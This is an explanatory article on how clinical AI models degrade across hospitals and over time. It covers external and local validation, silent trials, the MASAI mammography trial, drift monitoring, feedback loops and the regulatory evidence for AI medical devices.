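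The researchers also tested the Boston models at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. On patients from 2020, ADAPT's AUROC, averaged over models of different ages, was lower at Duke (0.800) than in Boston (0.881). When the years of training and testing matched, its average AUROC was higher at Duke (0.846) than in Boston (0.815). The 2020 comparison is a better measure of the effect of moving the models to Duke, because Duke's records begin only in 2015 and the matched-year averages therefore cover different years at the two sites.

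ADAPT can prepare a model only for future data that resemble a mixture of past data, and Xiong and colleagues accept that a new pandemic would need other measures. They tested it on a sample with 20 patients without a suicide attempt for every patient with one. Attempts are much rarer in real clinics, so the positive predictive value would be far lower there.

### Does training for invariance help?

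If models fail because they learn patterns specific to particular hospitals, developers could try to train them not to rely on those patterns. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) added a second network that predicts the hospital from the main model's internal representation of a patient. The main model is trained to predict the outcome while making the second network fail. Training also penalizes the main model if the best way to predict the outcome from the representation differs between hospitals. The researchers trained the model on data from three hospital systems to predict death, readmission and deterioration, then tested it on a fourth.

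| | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC at the unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| Training for invariance | 0.867 | 0.842 |

The 2.3-point gain closed about half of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, and calibration also improved. But the paper's tables give no margins of error and report results for only one unseen hospital, so it is hard to tell how well the result would hold at a fifth hospital.

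Other results from 2026 agree. Zhu and colleagues gained about 3.5 points when moving a model between two American intensive care databases, in experiments they call exploratory. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of six methods for grading prostate cancer on MRI scans, which left out one source of images at a time. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.678 on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.613 for ordinary training. Choosing the best of six methods after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates its advantage, and 0.678 is still low for a tool that would influence treatment.

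Earlier comparisons were less encouraging. Zhu and colleagues cite DomainBed, a benchmark that compared such methods under controlled conditions, where ordinary training was hard to beat. New methods often look better when their inventors have tuned them more carefully than the alternative. Also, if one hospital treats sicker patients than another, signs of severe disease help to identify the hospital, so a model that learns to discard information about the hospital may lose some of those signs.

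## Testing where the system is used

Suppose hospital A's pneumonia tool has also done well at hospital B, and hospital C is thinking of buying it. The developer could argue as follows:

1. The tool kept its sensitivity and specificity above the stated floor at hospital B, which supplied none of its training data.
2. A tool that does this does not depend on features peculiar to hospital A.
3. A tool that does not depend on such features will stay above the floor wherever hospitals use it for the same purpose.
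4. Therefore, the tool is robust, and hospital C can use it without a test of its own.

The second step fails if hospitals A and B share the feature. For example, if both X-ray their sickest patients on the same make of portable machine, a tool that recognizes the machine will pass at both. Critics of external validation mostly attack the third step.

### External or local validation?

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect performance to vary: patients differ between places, measurements differ, and both change over time. One example is a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in the hospital. In tests on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, its average AUROC was 0.77, but in a new group the AUROC could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths could be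 anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted, so even after these tests, a new hospital could not have known whether the model would overstate its patients' risk fourfold or understate it by almost half.

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) object to the assumption that a good model must also work elsewhere. They imagine a large hospital that builds a system to predict which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. The system works there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because only the large hospital has a program to control the use of antibiotics. This failure is a good reason for the rural hospital not to use the system, but the large hospital can keep using it.

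In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at intervals. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how.

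The other two groups do not go that far. Van Calster and colleagues want more external validation at many sites, followed by a local check. Futoma and colleagues accept that only data from several hospitals can show whether a model transfers to a new hospital.

The dispute is partly about terminology. When hospital C tests a finished model on its own patients, the test is an external validation by the usual definition, because the hospital supplied none of the development data. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) offer the title phrase as a clearer term for estimating how well a model performs in the population and setting where people intend to use it. People still disagree about whether hospital C also needs results from hospitals that are unlike it.

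One reason to want them is that many hospitals cannot run a good test alone. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. At the outpatient clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia, 100 cases means 5,000 X-rays. If the clinic takes 1,000 a year, collecting them takes five years, and the patients may change over that time. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Hospitals also need people who can run the test, and *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* (Ali, Prikshat and colleagues, 2026) lists size, money and access to specialists among the factors that influence whether hospitals adopt AI. Mitchell, Dee and Celi, in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that continued underrepresentation of regions with little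 data may perpetuate health inequity. Strictly requiring local testing could add to this, because the hospitals with the fewest records would have to go without the tool or use it untested.

Outside tests also catch shortcuts that a local test can miss. The hospitals that supplied Zech and colleagues' training data could have repeated their own tests every year and still favored a model that did badly in Indiana. A local test in Indiana would have exposed the problem there, but every other buyer would have had to discover it separately. An outside test can also correct official advice. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* cites an independent test that revealed the poor calibration of the Framingham heart risk score while Britain's health guidance body was still recommending it.

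The same article criticizes journals that refuse to publish a new model without external validation, because this encourages researchers to use whatever outside data they can get, even if the sample is tiny or unrepresentative. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for external validation on samples that are large enough and representative.

The developer's argument therefore fails at its third step, but the remedy is to add a local test and keep the outside ones. Results from many hospitals show how much performance varies and whether the model is worth trying, and Hospital C's own test then shows whether to use it there. A small hospital could reasonably rely more on results from similar hospitals, as Futoma and colleagues suggest for neighbors with nearly the same practices. A large hospital could build its own model. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning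 models in healthcare* reports that in intensive care, simpler models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere.

### From stored records to supervised use

Local testing can proceed in stages, each of which exposes patients to a little more risk than the one before.

| Stage | What happens | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective check | The hospital runs the system on its own stored cases | Faults in the live data |
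| Silent trial | The system runs on live patients, but those who treat them do not see its output | How staff respond to it |
| Supervised use | Staff see the output, and a clinician confirms each decision | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides which patients' care involves the system | Effects in other settings or after later changes |
| Monitoring | The hospital tracks inputs, outputs and diagnoses during normal use | What would have happened without the system |

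Little evidence has been published from the later stages. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18. Few of these studies followed systems in live use, and most of the evidence from live use came from wealthy countries and from radiology.

The retrospective check is inexpensive and can rule out a bad model in days. But stored data can differ from live data in ways unrelated to the patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem with a model for infants with swollen kidneys. The swelling often goes away, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery, and the model estimates from ultrasound images which children do. On a random fifth of the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92%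 and a specificity of 69%.

From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model silently on new patients. On 523 kidney scans from 150 children, the AUROC was 0.50. The model classified every kidney as obstructed, so sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0%.

The team first suspected a change in the patients. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and the proportion of left to right kidneys had changed. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files, which discard fine detail, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. Running the new images through the same cropping and adjustment made no difference, but saving them as JPEG files and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.84.

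The patients, the scans and the model stayed the same and only the file format changed, so the format must have caused most of the loss. Hardly anyone would have thought to test a change of format, since a doctor would see the same kidney in both files.

The repair was incomplete. At the threshold that the developers had set on earlier data to give 90% sensitivity, the model now had 99% sensitivity but only 26% specificity, so it would still have flagged about three quarters of the kidneys without an obstruction. The researchers then retrained it on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial on 202 more children, in which the AUROC was 0.92 and specificity was 52%. These figures are less certain than you would expect from the number of scans, because only 45 children in the first trial and 28 in the second had an obstruction.

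Other silent trials have found smaller changes. *From prediction to practice* reports a trial of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. A hospital tested it on 5,882 appointments over 13 months, and the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. The model's most informative input was whether the stated reason for the appointment was "None Given". That label applied to about 13% to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but a change in clerical habits later reduced its share to 5% or 6%.

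A silent trial has to last long enough to include the variation that matters and to collect enough cases. Hospital A's trial would need to include a winter, when pneumonia is more common. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent trial of about a month in 2020, with 375 X-ray exams. Patients got worse within four days after 38 of the exams (10.1%), half the rate in the stored test data. The trial showed that prevalence in use can differ from prevalence in test data, but with 38 cases, a sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

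In supervised use, staff see the output, but the hospital limits how much depends on it. At hospital A, radiologists could write down their own reading before looking at the tool's answer, then note whether they changed their minds. If they often abandon correct readings because the tool disagrees, the hospital has found automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. El Arab and colleagues list extra work for staff and signs of this bias among the failures that studies reported. A silent trial in the Thai eye clinics could have counted the rejected photographs but not the needless journeys, which began only when nurses acted on the rejections.

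### A randomized trial of breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a commercial AI system for reading mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10.

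The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found by screening, so a program should have as few as possible.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
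| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than in the control group. This margin is a tolerance in Freiesleben and Grote's sense. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support passed, though narrowly. Because that range includes zero difference, the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. AusDoc's headline and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which is headed "Fewer missed cancer cases", both suggest that it did.

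The rise in sensitivity is better supported but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that screening found. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, in which case finding them earlier would be an advantage, and some might never have caused harm. The trial has not yet shown how many there were of each, or whether fewer women die. The clearest practical gain is that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

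Random assignment in the trial gives both groups a similar mix of women, machines and radiologists, so the comparison isolates the effect of AI support within that mix. The comparison does not by itself show that the effect would be the same in a different mix. Gommers and colleagues report that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, which is direct evidence about two factors that could change the effect. The gain did not hold for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Sweden has experienced readers, and two of them normally read each mammogram. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, both baseline performance and the effect of AI support could differ, so a program there would need its own evidence.

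### Detecting drift

A trial ends, but the data keep changing. Monitoring software usually looks for drift, a change in the data over time, by comparing a recent batch of inputs or outputs with a reference batch from a period when the system worked well. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues use in their software. Let P be the distribution in the reference batch, Q the distribution in the recent one and M the average of the two:

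distance = √(½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)),

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / M(x)).

The sum is over every value x the input can take. The distance is 0 if the batches have the same distribution and 1 if they have no values in common.

In this example, the share of the hospital's patients who have their X-ray in bed rises from 10% to 50%. The original distribution P is 10% and 90%, the new distribution Q is 50% and 50%, and their average M is 30% and 70%. The KL divergences of P and Q from M are 0.168 and 0.126 bits. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of their mean, 0.38.

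A distance of 0.38 can be a problem for one tool and not for another. The earlier tool, which did much worse on patients in bed, would fall from 91.5% accuracy to 77.5%. A tool that was right for 90% of both groups would stay at 90%, even though the distance would be the same. An alarm based only on the inputs would go off in both cases.

The opposite mistake, missing a real loss of accuracy, is more dangerous. In a concept shift, accuracy can collapse even when the distance between old and new inputs stays at zero. When hospital A's tool began to flag far fewer patients, the hospital needed a few diagnoses to find the reason, because the images could not show it. Of the 884 patients per 1,000 whom the tool did not flag, 2 have pneumonia if the disease has become rarer and 164 if a new infection leaves no trace on the X-ray. If the hospital followed up 50 of these patients at random, it would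 expect to find no cases, or almost none, in the first situation and about nine in the second.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detection methods on chest X-rays, using both the natural drift that came with COVID-19 and drift that the researchers created. It found that detection depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics. It also found that monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect drift, so a hospital cannot treat steady accuracy as proof that its patients have stayed the same, or a drift alarm as proof that accuracy has fallen. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026) addresses what has changed when these signals disagree, and what action that justifies.

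The number of images matters because small batches differ by chance. If 10% of patients have their X-ray in bed, a batch of 20 could easily contain none, or as many as four. A hospital that compared such batches every day would either get frequent false alarms or set the alarm threshold so high that it missed real changes.

Even a hospital that has the diagnoses can miss a model's decline if it tracks the wrong measure. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in the hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Over the same years, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Monitoring only the AUROC would therefore have missed that the predicted risk went from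 about a third above the actual death rate to almost three times that rate. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that a stable overall figure can also hide drift within one group of patients.

Much of the advice on monitoring leaves out details that a hospital has to decide. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, found that the literature still does not fully specify which measures to use, what level should trigger action, how often to check or who is responsible. Hospital A, for example, might check the final diagnoses of 200 random patients each quarter and stop using the tool if sensitivity is clearly below the floor. At the hospital's usual prevalence, though, only about 40 of those patients would have pneumonia, so it would need several quarters of data, or a sample weighted toward likely cases, to detect anything but a large drop in sensitivity.

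### Models that change their own data

The model itself causes some of the change in a hospital's data. If staff act on a warning and prevent the predicted event, the record shows a warning but no event, which looks like a false alarm. If a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment, it can help cause the outcome it predicts.

A hypothetical model predicts which patients on a ward are about to get worse. It flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without any warning, 40 of those 100 would get worse, as would 18 of the other 900. Once the model is in use, prompt treatment prevents 30 of the 40 cases. A second hypothetical model flags 100 of 200 intensive care patients as too ill to benefit from a demanding treatment. When all 200 get the treatment, 60 of the flagged patients die, as do 20 of the others. When doctors withhold the treatment from the flagged patients, 90 of them die.

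| | Bad outcomes, flagged patients | Bad outcomes, other patients | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning model, before use | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 40% | 69% |
| Warning model, in use | 10 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 10% | 36% |
| Treatment model, before use | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60% | 75% |
| Treatment model, in use | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 90% | 82% |

A hospital that monitored only accuracy would switch off the first model because its accuracy now looks much worse, even though using it spared 30 patients. The hospital would keep the second model, whose use led to 30 deaths, because its accuracy looks better than before.

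van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine the second kind of model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted chance of survival of at least 10%, and the model puts people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant below that line. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If the technology improves enough to save them, nobody at the hospital will find out, because none of these patients gets the treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that this obstacle to learning is the core problem, and that it exists even when the prediction did not change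 the outcome. A patient who would have died anyway still leaves a record that seems to support the decision to withhold treatment.

Good calibration does not show that a model helps patients. If predicted risks match observed outcomes both before and after a model comes into use, then outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk have, on average, stayed the same, which would be disappointing for a model meant to prevent deaths.

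The problem also complicates the recurring local validation that Youssef and colleagues recommend, because they want hospitals to retrain models as well as test them. A version of the warning model retrained on data from normal use would learn that patients with the signs it flags seldom get worse, and might stop flagging them. Treatment has had a similar effect on records where no model was in use. Futoma and colleagues recall that, in one set of records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it because they had received more intensive care. A model trained on those records without accounting for that care would predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

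Data from a silent trial do not have this flaw, since no one who treats the patients has seen the predictions, so they are worth keeping as a reference after the system goes live. The hospital can then also record who received which treatment after a warning, which helps but cannot show what would have happened otherwise. While it is still unclear whether the output helps patients, the most reliable check is to withhold it for a randomly chosen group and compare outcomes. In the example, this comparison would show 58 patients per 1,000 getting worse without the warning model and 28 with it, regardless of any change in the model's positive predictive value.

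### What regulators require

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three main ways an AI device can reach the market in the United States. Most devices use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not have to show in a prospective trial that patients benefit. New kinds of device with low to moderate risk can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

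The FDA has adapted its guidance, which does not bind manufacturers, to systems that change. Under guidance finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, which could include retraining a model on each hospital's data, without a new application. In a draft guidance of January 2025 that covers the whole life of a device, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report performance in relevant subgroups and explain how they will monitor the device in use.

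The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be robust. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Article 15 of the Act is more specific about feedback than about robustness in general, requiring developers of systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. As worded, this would not cover the treatment model in the example above, which stays fixed while the data around it change.

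*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence for every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025.

| | Devices | Share of all authorized |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
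| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or daily functioning | 3 | 0.2% |

In radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices, only three had a linked trial.

The count of 34 probably understates how many devices have been tested prospectively. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the summaries that the FDA publishes with its decisions, so they could miss a trial that began after a device was authorized. Their search could easily miss a university trial of software already on sale, like MASAI, and only one of the 34 trials had a purely academic sponsor. On the other hand, their table classifies four of the 34 as retrospective. Most devices would probably still lack a prospective trial after either correction, since even ten times as many trials would leave three quarters of the devices without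 one.

The existing trials provide little evidence about variation. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Twenty-three took place only in the United States, 25 had no more than 500 participants, and only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients.
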